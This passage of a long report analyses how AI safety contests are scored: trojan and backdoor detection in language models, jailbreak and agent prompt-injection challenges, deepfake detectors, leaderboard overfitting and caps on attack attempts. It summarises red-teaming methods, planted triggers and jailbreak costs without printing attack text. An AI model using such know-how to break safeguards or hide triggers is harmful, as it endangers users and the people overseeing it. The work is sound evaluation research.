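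The largest contest had 35,247 submissions and about 249,000 public test cases. By the formula above, a single team that made all of those submissions by guessing at random could have inflated its score by about 12 points. The actual gap between public and private scores was negligible. One reason is that real entrants have real data, and improving a model is easier than exploiting the leaderboard. Another is that the private score decides the prizes, so inflating the public score wins nothing. Blum and Hardt add that a person who uses the leaderboard only to see whether a new entry is clearly better than the last one is, in effect, following the Ladder voluntarily.

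This is the study that so surprised Sculley and colleagues. Roelofs and colleagues also question whether limiting the reuse of test data makes results more reliable. I don't think their data can settle that, because Kaggle limited the rate of submissions throughout. The study shows that contests with submission limits, a hidden final test and mostly honest entrants suffer little from overfitting, but it can't show which of those three conditions were unnecessary.

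### Tuning on the test on purpose

Researchers have reused some public benchmarks far more than any contest's test set. Thousands of papers have used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images for it by the original procedure. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) recounts that accuracy was 11 to 14 per cent lower on the new images, but the models kept almost the same order. Fregonara and colleagues attribute most of the drop to a distribution shift. That fits the nearly unchanged order, because overfitting would probably have lowered some models' accuracy much more than others'. Roelofs and colleagues more cautiously note that a newly collected test set makes it hard to separate overfitting from distribution shift.

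Fregonara and colleagues avoided this difficulty by overfitting deliberately. They trained 36,000 models on five image and language tasks. For each type of model, they tried 30 random combinations of settings, such as how fast the model learns, and picked the best combination once by its score on separate validation data and once by its score on the test itself. Choosing on the test always raised the average score. The gain was less than 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, an image task with 60,000 examples in all, and between 1.3 and 2.8 points on a language task with 2,767 examples. When every model had this advantage, the ranking barely changed, and the top model stayed the same on all five tasks.

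However, when one model was tuned on the test and its rivals were tuned on validation data, that model moved up the ranking in 18 out of 40 cases. This is the comparison to worry about in safety work. If a company has spent a year adjusting its filter against a public set of attacks that a newcomer has never seen, the company will have an advantage on that set, even though the inflation is only a point or two.

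Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that trying 30 random settings is also a mild form of reuse, because no trial builds on the one before. An entrant who studies each score before choosing the next step could inflate the result more.

### TrojAI: a second hidden test

The evidence so far comes from prediction contests. TrojAI, a programme that the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity started in 2020, is closer to a safety contest. Its teams wrote detectors, programs that examine a finished model and estimate the probability that someone has planted a trojan in it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how NIST tested the detectors.

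Over the programme, NIST's evaluators and their partners built 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. For most rounds, they divided the models into training, test and holdout groups. They published the training models and kept the test models sequestered at NIST for testing submissions. A team could submit about once every 12 hours and saw its score on the test models. The evaluators used the holdout models to find out whether teams were fitting their detectors to the test models by trial and error.

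They had reason to check. The February 2021 round had 1,007 training models, 288 test models and 288 holdout models. A team making two submissions a day could make 60 in a month. If the leaderboard had shown accuracy, 60 rounds of coin tossing on 288 yes-or-no answers would have raised a worthless detector's score to about 64 per cent.

After the round, the evaluators ran the submitted detectors on all three groups and plotted the results for three teams. One team's early detectors did very well on the training models but badly on both hidden groups, which showed overfitting. Its next detector did worse on the training models but better on the hidden groups, and passed the threshold for beating the round. Another team improved gradually on both hidden groups. A third submitted many times and never came close to the threshold. None of the three teams had test scores significantly better than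 its holdout scores. The leaderboard had served its purpose of showing teams when their results on the training data were misleading.

That is encouraging, but the evidence comes from three teams in one round and is shown as graphs. Reese and colleagues also report a result that hints at the opposite: combining several detectors improved results on the test models, while results on the holdout models varied. The later rounds, on large language models, offered far less protection. One had 11 training models and 136 test models, another had 12 of each, and neither had a holdout. With so few models to train on, a team depends much more on leaderboard feedback, so a second hidden test would have been most useful in these rounds.

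A holdout doesn't reveal every kind of fitting to the score. TrojAI at first used a measure that penalised confident mistakes very heavily. Teams learned to trim extreme probabilities and spent a good deal of time doing so, although it made their detectors no better at telling clean models from bad ones. Trimming improves the holdout score just as much, so the gap between the two scores would not reveal it. The programme eventually switched to a measure that depends only on how well a detector separates the two kinds of model.

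### When submission limits matter

The exact limit on submissions probably matters little in a contest with a large test set, honest entrants and a hidden final phase. The case for a strict limit is stronger when a contest lacks any of these, as safety contests tend to.

The size of the test set matters most. Organisers can get a rough limit on submissions by rearranging the formula for the coin-tossing attack. To keep the possible inflation below five points, they can allow each team one scored submission for every 40 test cases, and to keep it below one point, one for every 1,000. With NIST's 288 models, a team could make seven submissions under the five-point limit. Real teams made more without visible harm, so the limit is a guide for organisers who can't rely on their entrants' good faith.

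Only independent cases should count towards the size of a test. In the brain-recording contest, 4,000 recordings came from just seven people, so a model that had adapted to those people had adapted to most of the test. Safety contests can easily have the same problem. For example, an organiser might test a filter on several thousand attack messages, all written for the 41 scenarios of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. If the messages for one scenario mostly succeed or fail together, the test effectively has closer to 41 cases than several thousand. The looser standard would then allow each team only one scored submission.

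Detailed feedback can make any such allowance meaningless, because the formula assumes that a team gets only one overall score. If the organiser also shows which cases the entry got wrong, a single submission on yes-or-no questions reveals every answer. People who build defences want to see the attacks that got through so that they can fix the weaknesses. An organiser can show them these attacks in the development phase, but then has to treat them as training material and use others for the final score.

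Chaibub Neto and colleagues object that a strict limit keeps teams from refining their work, which is what a leaderboard is for. TrojAI eased the problem by running a separate server where teams could check that their software worked. The server used a few of the published training models, so teams could debug as often as they liked without learning anything about the hidden ones. NIST also asked each team for an institutional contact at registration. This was for security reasons, but it also makes it harder for one team to enter under several names.

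This applies most strongly when the entries are defences or detectors. It does not carry over directly to contests in which the entries are attacks on a fixed model, where a limit can hide the model's weaknesses. Test sets for defences and detectors are usually small, and a filter can raise its score by recognising the particular attacks in the test instead of what makes them attacks. A second hidden set of similar attacks will expose a filter that has memorised the first set, but not one that has learned the style of attack common to both sets and would miss any other.

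## Whether scores survive new target behaviours and new models

An organiser has to change the kind of material to expose a filter that detects only one style of attack, and several contests have done this in their final phase. Some changed the forbidden acts or the models, while others changed the source of the test data or the form of the entry. Some scores fell sharply and others hardly moved, and it is often hard to tell why when an organiser changed several things at once.

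### Deepfakes from actors and from the internet

Facebook (now Meta) and its partners ran the Deepfake Detection Challenge on Kaggle from December 2019 to March 2020, with $1 million in prizes. A deepfake is a video in which a neural network has replaced one person's face with another's. Entrants submitted programs that estimated the probability that each video was a deepfake.

In the DeepFake Detection Challenge, entrants trained on 119,154 ten-second clips of paid actors, and the public leaderboard used 4,000 clips of other actors (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020, *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*). The final ranking used 10,000 clips that entrants never saw. Half showed additional actors, with some new distortions such as a dog-face filter, and the other half came from the internet.

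According to Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), the best model on the public set was right 82.56 per cent of the time. On the hidden set, the winning model was right 65.18 per cent of the time and no model reached 70 per cent, while guessing would give 50. The 82.56 and 65.18 figures are for different models, so the difference between them doesn't show how much any one model's accuracy fell. The winner had been fourth on the public leaderboard, and the models that finished second to fifth had been 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th.

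The organisers ranked entries by *log loss*, which is the average of −ln *p* over all clips, where *p* is the probability the program gave to the true answer. Lower is better, and a program that always answers 50 per cent scores 0.69. Dolhansky and colleagues published separate figures for the two halves of the hidden set.

| Team | Public rank | Log loss, actors | Log loss, internet | Log loss, all |
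|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov | 4 | 0.198 | 0.661 | 0.428 |
| WM | 37 | 0.179 | 0.681 | 0.428 |
| NTechLab | 6 | 0.170 | 0.704 | 0.435 |
| Eighteen Years Old | 10 | 0.188 | 0.683 | 0.435 |
| The Medics | 17 | 0.216 | 0.662 | 0.437 |

On the clips of actors, the winner did about as well as a program that always gives the right answer a probability of 82 per cent. On the internet clips, the equivalent figure is 52 per cent. New actors and new distortions therefore explain little of the poor overall result. The actor clips didn't include the one new faking method that the organisers had put in the public set, so any test of unfamiliar methods came from the internet clips.

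Log loss slightly understates how well the detectors did on internet videos, because it penalises confident mistakes heavily. Given a deepfake and a genuine video from the internet, the best detectors still scored the deepfake higher about 73 per cent of the time. They had some ability to tell the two apart, but their probabilities were probably too extreme.

NTechLab was the best of the five on actors and the worst on internet clips, and The Medics came close to the reverse. The table lists the five teams with the lowest totals, and those totals are almost equal, so a team that did better on one half had to do worse on the other. The contrast is therefore not evidence that skill on one kind of video harms skill on the other. Across all submissions, Dolhansky and colleagues found that good results on the two kinds of video went together. The new material changed the order of the leaders but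 not the broad order of the field, and even 37th place was in the top 2 per cent of 2,114 teams. *Assessment Framework for Deepfake Detection in Real-world Situations* (2023) adds that the top five finished so close together that removing a few fake clips, or adding a little more blur, might have reordered them.

More recent contests differ in whether they score unfamiliar material separately. *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection* (2026) describes one whose public test set drew on 6 of 13 video generators and 10 of 21 sources of genuine video. The private set drew on all of them and included the public set, so the final score blended familiar and unfamiliar material. A separate score for the seven new generators would show more directly whether the detectors generalise. *ESDD 2026* (2025) describes a contest on faked environmental sounds that did score the two separately. The organisers'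 baseline detectors made notably more errors on entirely new kinds of generator than on validation data, where 90 per cent of the samples came from familiar ones.

Rankings can stay largely the same on unseen data. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (2026) describes a competition whose organisers released the test set 24 hours before the deadline and allowed one submission. They then ran the top teams' programs on a second set that no entrant had seen. The ranking showed no major changes, which the organisers took as a sign that nobody had tuned a program on the first test set.

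### Trojans designed by a rival team

In a security contest, one group of entrants can create the shift that another group has to face. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 contest that tried this with image classifiers. In the primary round, entrants in one track had to tell clean networks from networks with trojans. The organisers scored each detector by the chance that it would give a random trojaned network a higher score than a random clean one, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. The winning team, Exness, scored 99.98 per cent, while three published baseline detectors scored between 63 and 74 per cent.

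Another track asked entrants to build trojans that existing detectors would miss. The organisers used the method of one of the top three teams to produce 1,000 networks for a final round, half of them with trojans. The three published detectors scored between 49 and 60 per cent on these networks. Two competing teams scored 100 per cent, and Exness scored 99.7 per cent.

Judged by the published detectors alone, the new trojans would have seemed almost undetectable. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that evading existing detectors gives no strong assurance that a trojan will evade all possible ones. The two rounds are not strictly comparable, since the first covered four image datasets and the final only handwritten digits. But the published detectors did significantly worse on the final-round trojans than on the organisers' own evasive ones, so the new trojans were harder for them to detect.

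The perfect scores also need careful interpretation. One of the two top teams used a classifier that works directly on a network's parameters. Such a classifier learns from labelled examples, so the team had probably trained it for trojans of this kind. If so, the final shows how well researchers can build a detector for a new threat when they have samples of it, which a company that downloads a model with an unknown trojan does not.

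### Five submissions in five days

The 2023 challenge moved to language models. From 26 July to 1 November, each team could make five submissions a day, up to 490 in all. The final phase lasted five days and allowed each team five submissions in total. As this phase began, Mazeika (2023) used *TDC 2023 Update* to tell entrants exactly what had changed.

In the red-teaming track, entrants wrote programs to make a model perform a list of forbidden behaviours. The organisers changed the behaviours for the final but kept the same models. (CodaLab's contest page describes a separate model for each phase, but Mazeika's later notice is explicit that the models were the same.) They released the new behaviours at the start of the final phase and let teams adapt their methods, as long as the methods stayed fully automatic. The final therefore tested whether a method could produce new attacks within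 a few days, not whether finished attacks would work for new behaviours.

In the detection track, the organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a language model that each made it produce one of 100 harmful outputs. Entrants knew all 100 outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. The final phase used new models with new triggers and outputs, and Mazeika warned that success rates might fall.

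The top scores hardly fell on new triggers. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, report that their team could produce every harmful output on its own machines and scored 97 and 98 per cent on the two final leaderboards. They attribute the missing points to rounding differences between ways of running the same model, not to the new triggers. Mazeika had warned entrants about a similar discrepancy between the contest server and their own computers, and had given them two ways to reproduce the server's behaviour.

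This near-perfect score covered only half of the task. The contest also scored *recall*, which measured how closely a team's triggers resembled the ones the organisers had planted. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the winning team's recall was 0.167. Random text scores about 0.14 to 0.16, because some words match by accident. Teams found their own triggers that made the model produce the harmful outputs, but nobody found the planted ones. The organisers ranked teams by the average of the two measures, so the winner's total of about 0.58 hid the fact that one score was near the maximum and the other was close to the score for random text. Neither measure left much room to see an effect from the change of models.

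The final models were harder. Straznickas and colleagues found that no small change could improve 5.5 per cent of the known planted triggers in the smaller development model and about 33 per cent in the final one. They also noticed an unexpected relation between triggers in the final models, which made their search much faster. Maloyan and colleagues describe how the search exploited it. Five days were enough for a strong team to tune its method to the final material. A cap of five submissions can't prevent this when teams have the models on their own computers.

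*Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026) describes a European Space Agency contest that had no final phase with changed targets. For three months, 217 teams had the same 45 spacecraft forecasting models, each with one hidden trigger, and submitted reconstructions of those triggers. The scores show how well people can recover those 45 triggers. They are much weaker evidence of whether a team's method would work on a forty-sixth model, because the team could have worked on each model by hand.

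### An undisclosed model in Singapore

Singapore's Global Challenge for Safe and Secure LLMs changed the models in one stage and the behaviours in the next. The national programme AI Singapore and a government cybersecurity research office ran the challenge's attack track from July to September 2024. According to Singapore International Cyber Week's *2024 Global Challenge for Safe and Secure LLMs (Track 1) Prize Giving* (2024), 32 of the 111 teams beat the organisers' baseline.

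*Global Challenge for Safe and Secure LLMs Track 1* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2024) includes the competition's leaderboards. In the first stage, Track 1A, entrants received a list of 50 forbidden behaviours and submitted one prompt for each. The organisers tried every prompt on two small open models that entrants knew about, Llama 2 and Vicuna, and on a third that was kept secret from them. The secret model tested *transfer*, which is how well an attack found on one model works on another.

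To combine the three success rates, the organisers used the *harmonic mean*, which is the number of models divided by the sum of 1/rate. In their example, a team succeeds on 80 per cent of the behaviours with one model, 20 per cent with another and 50 per cent with a third. The ordinary average is 50 per cent, but the harmonic mean is

3 / (1/0.80 + 1/0.20 + 1/0.50) ≈ 0.36

The weakest result lowers the score sharply, and a complete failure on any one model reduces it to zero, so a team can't win by breaking two easy models and ignoring a hard one.

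Adding the secret model barely changed the scores. The winner, DeepAttack, had a harmonic mean of 0.970 on the two known models and 0.973 on all three. None of the ten finalists' scores moved by more than four points, and the top five kept their order. The attacks transferred well, although the test was not very demanding. Entrants had to write prompts that worked on both known models, which discouraged them from exploiting the quirks of either. The secret model was also easier to attack than Llama 2 for seven of the ten finalists. Hacktech, for example, succeeded on 76 per cent of the behaviours with the secret model and 62 per cent with Llama 2.

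A different secret model could have given a different result. Fifty behaviours are enough to estimate roughly how much a rate varies between behaviours, but one secret model can't show how much it varies between models. To claim that attacks transfer to models in general, an organiser would need to test them on many models.

### Thirty-five behaviours that entrants had not seen

In Track 1B, the organisers kept Llama 2, added two secret models and replaced all the behaviours with 35 new ones that they did not disclose to entrants. Entrants submitted a program, which the organisers ran to generate the prompts. The table shows the share of behaviours on which each team succeeded. The figures come from the private leaderboards, except for hacktech's in Track 1B, which appears only on the public one.

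| Team | Llama 2, 50 known behaviours | Llama 2, 35 unseen behaviours | Two secret models, 35 unseen behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAttack | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.86 and 0.91 |
| ModelCrackers | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.80 and 0.74 |
| ARedTeam | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.71 and 0.83 |
| Safety_LLM_Astar | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.80 and 0.71 |
| suibianwanwan | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.63 and 0.69 |
| ateam | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.51 and 0.66 |
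| hacktech | 0.62 | 0.06 | – |

Ateam and hacktech were level on Llama 2 in the first stage and far apart in the second. DeepAttack succeeded on 48 of 50 behaviours and then on 32 of 35, a difference that chance could easily produce. Hacktech fell from 31 of 50 to 2 of 35, which chance cannot plausibly explain. The other falls are less certain individually, because one behaviour in the second stage is worth nearly three percentage points. But all seven teams did worse, so the second stage was probably harder.

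Both the target behaviours and the form of the entry changed between Track 1A and Track 1B, so the table alone can't show which teams had attacks that generalised. In Track 1A, a team could work on each prompt for as long as it liked and submit only the ones that worked. In Track 1B, its program had to find a prompt unaided, on a machine the team did not control. A program that fails for technical reasons looks the same in this table as one whose attacks don't generalise.

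According to the winners' own account, which Jia and colleagues include, DeepAttack cut its maximum number of search steps to a tenth and the size of each step to a quarter because the organisers limited computing in Track 1B. Its program succeeded on 66 per cent of the unseen behaviours with Llama 2 when it started from scratch, and on 91 per cent when the team let it reuse material from Track 1A. Much of the winner's lead on new behaviours therefore came from what it had already learned about an old model. An outside attacker who had studied the same model would have this advantage too, but it may not help much against a model that the attacker has never seen.

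The organisers could have separated these causes by also running the submitted programs on the original 50 behaviours. A lower score there than in Track 1A would show the effect of the change to automatic programs and the limit on computing. Any further fall on the 35 new behaviours would show the effect of the behaviours themselves. The organisers of the deepfake competition had done something similar by reporting the two halves of their hidden set separately.

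Track 1B also shows how much the harmonic mean can matter. Da Best Team succeeded on 60 and 71 per cent of the behaviours with the two secret models but only 11 per cent with Llama 2. Its ordinary average was 0.48, close to ateam's 0.51. Their harmonic means were 0.25 and 0.49. A lab that wants to know whether anyone can break its model would need the three separate rates, since a low combined score can hide a serious weakness in two of the models. (Five reviewers later re-marked the top five entries by hand, which swapped second and third place.)

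The second stage greatly changed the assessment of the attackers but changed that of Llama 2 very little, because the best attacker still succeeded on more than nine behaviours in ten. If hacktech had been the only entrant, the same 35 behaviours would have made the model look safe. An organiser who wants to measure a model should pay most attention to the strongest attacks after the shift, because an average over all the teams mixes the model's resistance to attack with the failures of weaker programs.

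A second track, on defence, followed in early 2025. According to AI Singapore's *Global Challenge for Safe and Secure LLMs*, teams had to protect three models by changing only the models' inputs. Like Track 1, it had two stages, with deadlines on 11 and 25 February. AI Singapore does not seem to have published the scores. They would be valuable because Track 1 shows only how attacks perform when the task changes, and defences may perform quite differently.

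### How closely a chosen shift resembles real change

The organisers in Singapore drew up one list of 85 behaviours under seven themes, such as fraud and false information, and used 50 in the first stage and 35 in the second. The 35 were new to the entrants but came from the same list. Success on them is good evidence about other behaviours the same people might have written under those themes, and weaker evidence about behaviours nobody has thought to list. Chouldechova and colleagues raise this issue when they ask which wider set of attacks a success rate describes.

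The Deepfake Detection Challenge came closer to real conditions by using internet videos, but half of its clips were fakes. Dolhansky and colleagues note that outside the contest, fewer than one video in a million may be a deepfake. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of genuine videos. On the contest's even split, about 99 per cent of its flags would be correct. If one video in a million were fake, only about one flag in 11,000 would be correct, simply because fakes are rarer.

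Entrants in the 2023 trojan contest had help that a real investigator would lack. They knew the full list of harmful outputs and some of the triggers, and they had a copy of the model from before the tampering. Straznickas and colleagues suspect that finding the triggers could be impossible without this help. The final phase used new triggers but kept all the help, so it tested only a small part of how real use differs from the contest.

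An organiser can also wait for new models and test them with the attacks already collected. After *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a contest in which entrants wrote emails to hijack an AI assistant, the organisers replayed the attacks on larger and more recent models, including GPT-5. Unlike target behaviours that an organiser holds in reserve, these models were not designed to make the final phase harder, so they test the results against a change that arose independently of the contest. But the replayed attacks cannot adapt. If they fail on a new model, its developer may have made it more secure in general or may only have dealt with attacks of that kind. *The Attacker Moves Second* gives reason to expect that a new attacker, who can adapt to the model, would succeed more often than the replay.

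Releasing new targets while people are still attacking avoids this weakness. In the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 contest with Gray Swan, the organisers released 44 target behaviours in four waves over a month. Attackers could apply what they had learned in one wave to the next, as a criminal would. The drawback is that a change in the success rate between waves could come from harder behaviours or from better attackers.

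Gray Swan and the government institutes seem to be right that results fade, at least for detectors. Detectors did far worse on internet deepfakes, and also on trojans that a rival had designed, until entrants could adapt to those trojans. The best attacks worked almost as well on new behaviours and undisclosed models, but weaker ones often did not.

### When a change is merely unfair

A changed final phase is unfair to entrants if they lose for reasons unrelated to the skill the contest is meant to rank. Facebook's own team, which was not eligible for prizes, got no score on the final leaderboard of the Deepfake Detection Challenge because its program had run-time problems. The missing score is no evidence of how well the program detected deepfakes. A separate server for trial runs, like TrojAI's, would prevent many such failures.

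A difficult change can still be fair. The deepfake contest's rules did not allow entrants to train on YouTube videos, although half of the final clips came from the internet. The organisers also put the logos of YouTube deepfake channels on genuine videos, to catch models that had learned to associate those channels with fakes. This was hard on entrants, but the same rule applied to everyone, and Meta wanted to know how well detectors would work on unfamiliar material. Mazeika took a gentler approach in 2023, describing each change in advance and warning that scores might drop. This gave teams a reason to build general methods and weakened the test only slightly.

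The recall score in the 2023 contest was useless because even the best teams did about as well as random text. Small differences between them were mostly luck, yet recall counted for half of the total score. An organiser can catch this problem before the contest starts by checking what a random entry would score and whether any known method does clearly better.

A lab that relies on the result will be too cautious if an awkward final phase makes a good detector score poorly, and not cautious enough if it makes good attackers score poorly.

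## Whether attackers should have a limited number of attempts

A low limit on attempts can make good attackers score poorly. Prediction contests routinely limit submissions, but in a red-teaming contest a limit can restrict either how many finished attacks an entrant may have scored for a prize or how many attacks the entrant may try on the model while looking for one that works. Only the second kind of limit reduces the search budget.

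The 2023 trojan contest limited only scored attempts, because teams could test as many attacks on their own computers as time allowed. In an online arena, every trial passes through the organiser's system, so a cap on attempts limits how many attacks teams can try.

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes an experiment that separated developing attacks from scoring them. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks against an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a random sample of office tasks, then measured their success on held-out tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time and the strongest new one 81 per cent. The held-out tasks made the scoring as strict as in a prediction contest, but if the team had been unable to test attacks on the model first, its success rate would probably have been much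 closer to 11 per cent.

### How success grows with the number of attempts

The chatbot in the earlier example gives way once in every 200 independent attempts on average. If attackers are limited to 100 attempts, they have a 39 per cent chance of at least one success, so the chatbot would finish without a recorded failure about 61 per cent of the time.

Attackers who learn from their failures will succeed sooner than this calculation predicts. But target behaviours also differ in difficulty, which has the opposite effect. The table compares two invented models, both with an average success rate of 0.5 per cent per attempt. It gives the percentage of behaviours on which an attacker who learns nothing would succeed at least once.

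| Attempts on each behaviour | Every behaviour has a 0.5% chance | One behaviour in ten has a 5% chance, the rest none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 4 |
| 100 | 39 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 99 | 10 |

CAISI's data show a similar effect. Its staff took five forbidden tasks, from sending a harmless email to a stranger to holding the user's files to ransom, and repeated each attack 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57 per cent after one attempt to 80 per cent after 25. If every attack had had a 57 per cent chance of success on each attempt, the rate after 25 would almost certainly have been 100 per cent, so some of the attacks must have failed nearly every time.

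An organiser who stops at 100 attempts will have trouble calculating what would have happened at 1,000, because the result at 1,000 depends mostly on the hardest requests, and the first 100 attempts reveal very little about those. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) discusses such calculations for attacks that rely on many attempts. One group extrapolated from 100 to 1,000 by assuming a spread of difficulty across requests that gives a power law, a curve on which each tenfold increase in attempts has the same proportional effect. *Escaping Alignment* assumes a different spread and finds that success does not follow a clean power law.

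A tight cap on attempts can also halve the apparent vulnerability of a strong model while making little difference to the results of weak ones. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports that an automated attacker reached its target within ten attempts on every behaviour with the small open model Qwen3-8B, and on 96 per cent with a larger Llama model. Ten more attempts changed little. In *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026), another automated attacker succeeded on 14 per cent of behaviours against Claude Haiku 5.5 with five queries and on 31 per cent with 40. Against five open models, the same attacker averaged 84 per cent with ten queries and 87 per cent with 40.

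### Nine hundred and forty-five battles

*Adaptive Adversaries* provides the most direct evidence that attackers learn. It tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as attackers against one another and themselves. In each battle, one model played an agent with an ordinary job, such as reviewing expense claims, and the attacker wrote text for that agent to read. The attacker had up to 15 rounds to get a forbidden result. It could see its earlier texts, the agent's replies and feedback from the scoring program, while the agent started afresh each round. Each of the nine pairings fought five battles in each of 21 scenarios, for a total of 945.

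The table shows the percentage of battles that attackers had won by a given round.

| Rounds counted | Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 13.0 |
| 15 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 16.8 |

The first row alone makes all three models look nearly unbreakable. The overall rate was still rising at round 15, the limit the researchers had set to save computing. The ten-round cap they used in the competition run alongside this study would have missed 23 of the 108 successes.

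The cap even affects which model comes first. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate after three, five and ten rounds, and Opus had the lowest after 15. The gap between them is well within what chance would produce, so an organiser who published results for only one cap would have named a winner that the data don't support.

The researchers obtained the figures for the lower caps in the table by cutting the same battles short, so no attacker actually played under those caps. An attacker that knew it had only one round might have put more effort into it, whereas one with 15 can spend the first few finding out how the defender reacts. The first row therefore probably understates what a carefully prepared single attempt could do.

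A second experiment isolated the effect of learning. In three of the scenarios, some attackers could see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies, while others started from nothing each time. Both groups had 15 attempts per battle. The attackers with a history won 13 of 36 battles and the others won none. Chance can't plausibly explain that difference, although with only 36 battles the true win rate for attackers without a history could be as high as about 10 per cent. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the defender had approved code that the attacker had already repaired. Claude Opus won 11 of the 13 and GPT-5.4 won two, so attackers seem to differ a good deal in how well they use what they learn.

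Fifteen attempts with feedback were worth much more than 15 without, so readers can't use a cap on attempts to judge how hard an attacker tried unless the organiser also explains what the attacker could see.

In these battles, attackers succeeded less often when the defender could remember earlier rounds. An attacker whose instructions were written for a defender with no memory succeeded in 31 of 54 battles against such a defender, but in only 17 of 54 against one that remembered. When the attacker's instructions also took account of the defender's memory, it succeeded in 8 of 54. A contest that resets the conversation after every attempt may therefore overstate the danger to a system that keeps a record of its users.

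The researchers also pooled the three attackers' results. The best single attacker found 15, 16 and 24 distinct successful inputs against the three defenders, while all three attackers together found 25, 30 and 53. That is 1.7 to 2.2 times as many, but it took three times as many battles. Two inputs counted as the same only if their wording was identical, and no two attackers produced identical wording, so the pooled figures are the three attackers' totals added together.

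The number of scenarios broken gives a better idea of what the extra attackers contributed. Against Opus, the best single attacker broke seven scenarios, and the other two broke no others. Adding those two raised the total from eight to nine against GPT-5.4 and from nine to 12 against Gemini. Using more varied attackers exposed new weaknesses, mostly in Gemini, which was already the weakest defender.

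These attackers were language models, which sometimes refuse to write an attack. Human attackers don't have this restriction, and some will keep trying for weeks.

### A month of human attackers

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports on the Agent Red Teaming challenge, which Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. In 44 scenarios, participants tried to make agents leak private data, pursue unauthorised aims, produce prohibited content or take prohibited actions. They made 1.8 million attempts, an average of about 900 each, and succeeded more than 60,000 times.

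Gray Swan published the success rate of attacks on each of the 22 models, ranging from 1.47 per cent of attempts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode to 6.49 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. By that measure, the best model was more than four times as robust as the worst. But participants succeeded on all 44 behaviours with every model. They made about 110,000 attempts on the most robust one, or roughly 2,500 per behaviour. With the full budget of attempts, the models differed only in how much work it took to break them.

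One successful attack also made others easier. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a single attack that, with minimal changes, worked against one of Google's models on 58 per cent of all behaviours. An attacker who finds such an attack has a far better chance on every later attempt, and the formula for independent attempts does not account for this.

Equal caps would not have put equal pressure on the models. OpenAI's o3 joined near the end and faced about 14,000 attempts, while several other models faced more than 100,000. The attack success rate against it was 2.50 per cent, but the organisers warn that the late start may have inflated this figure. By then the attackers had practised on other models for weeks.

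Allowing so many attempts also made it hard to rank the top participants for prizes. The top five all finished with 924 distinct breaks, out of at most 968 combinations of a model and a behaviour, and Gray Swan separated them by speed. The identical totals suggest that all five had broken everything that counted. To rank such strong attackers, an organiser could give the highest prizes to those who needed the fewest attempts, or have everyone submit a few finished attacks for scoring on new behaviours. Participants could still search freely beforehand under either rule.

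After the contest, the researchers made a benchmark from 4,700 of the successful attacks. For each combination of model and behaviour, they kept up to five attacks that a stricter judge also accepted. They then replayed these attacks to produce the steep curve described earlier, from a single query to ten. The curve therefore describes an attacker who starts with a large collection of attacks known to have worked. Someone starting from nothing would usually need many more attempts. However, attackers do share what works, and the collection was also effective against two models that were not in the contest.

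Newer models have done far better on this benchmark. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on one of Anthropic's published safety assessments, the success rate against Claude Mythos Preview stayed close to zero even at 100 attempts. A rate that is still near zero after 100 attempts is much better evidence of robustness than a low rate on the first attempt. But if the attempts draw on attacks that people developed for older models, it is weaker evidence than a failed search for new attacks.

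### What it costs to break a model

Attempts are an awkward unit, since one may take a few seconds and another a week of preparation. The research nonprofit FAR.AI uses dollars instead. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates what an attacker would spend to find a *universal jailbreak*, meaning one that works on at least three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

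They collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, and used a program to combine them at random into 1,000 candidate jailbreaks. Running every candidate on all 360 test requests would have cost too much, so they first tried each one on eight requests per field. If it worked at least half the time in a field, they tried it on 24 more from that field. They ran candidates that also passed this second round on all 72 requests in the field.

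In July 2026 this search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of $58, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an average cost of $278. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

A simple average counts ten variants of one trick as ten discoveries. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the cost for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak, tests candidates one at a time and stops at the first that works reliably:

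expected cost ≈ price per try × tries per candidate × candidates per success × correction for near-duplicates

In a hypothetical case, each try costs five cents. The attacker gives every candidate eight tries, and one candidate in ten does well enough to get another 95. That averages 17.5 tries per candidate, or about 88 cents. If one candidate in 50 is a universal jailbreak, the attacker should expect to spend about $44 to find one. If every ten successful candidates contain only five separate ideas, the estimate doubles to about $88.

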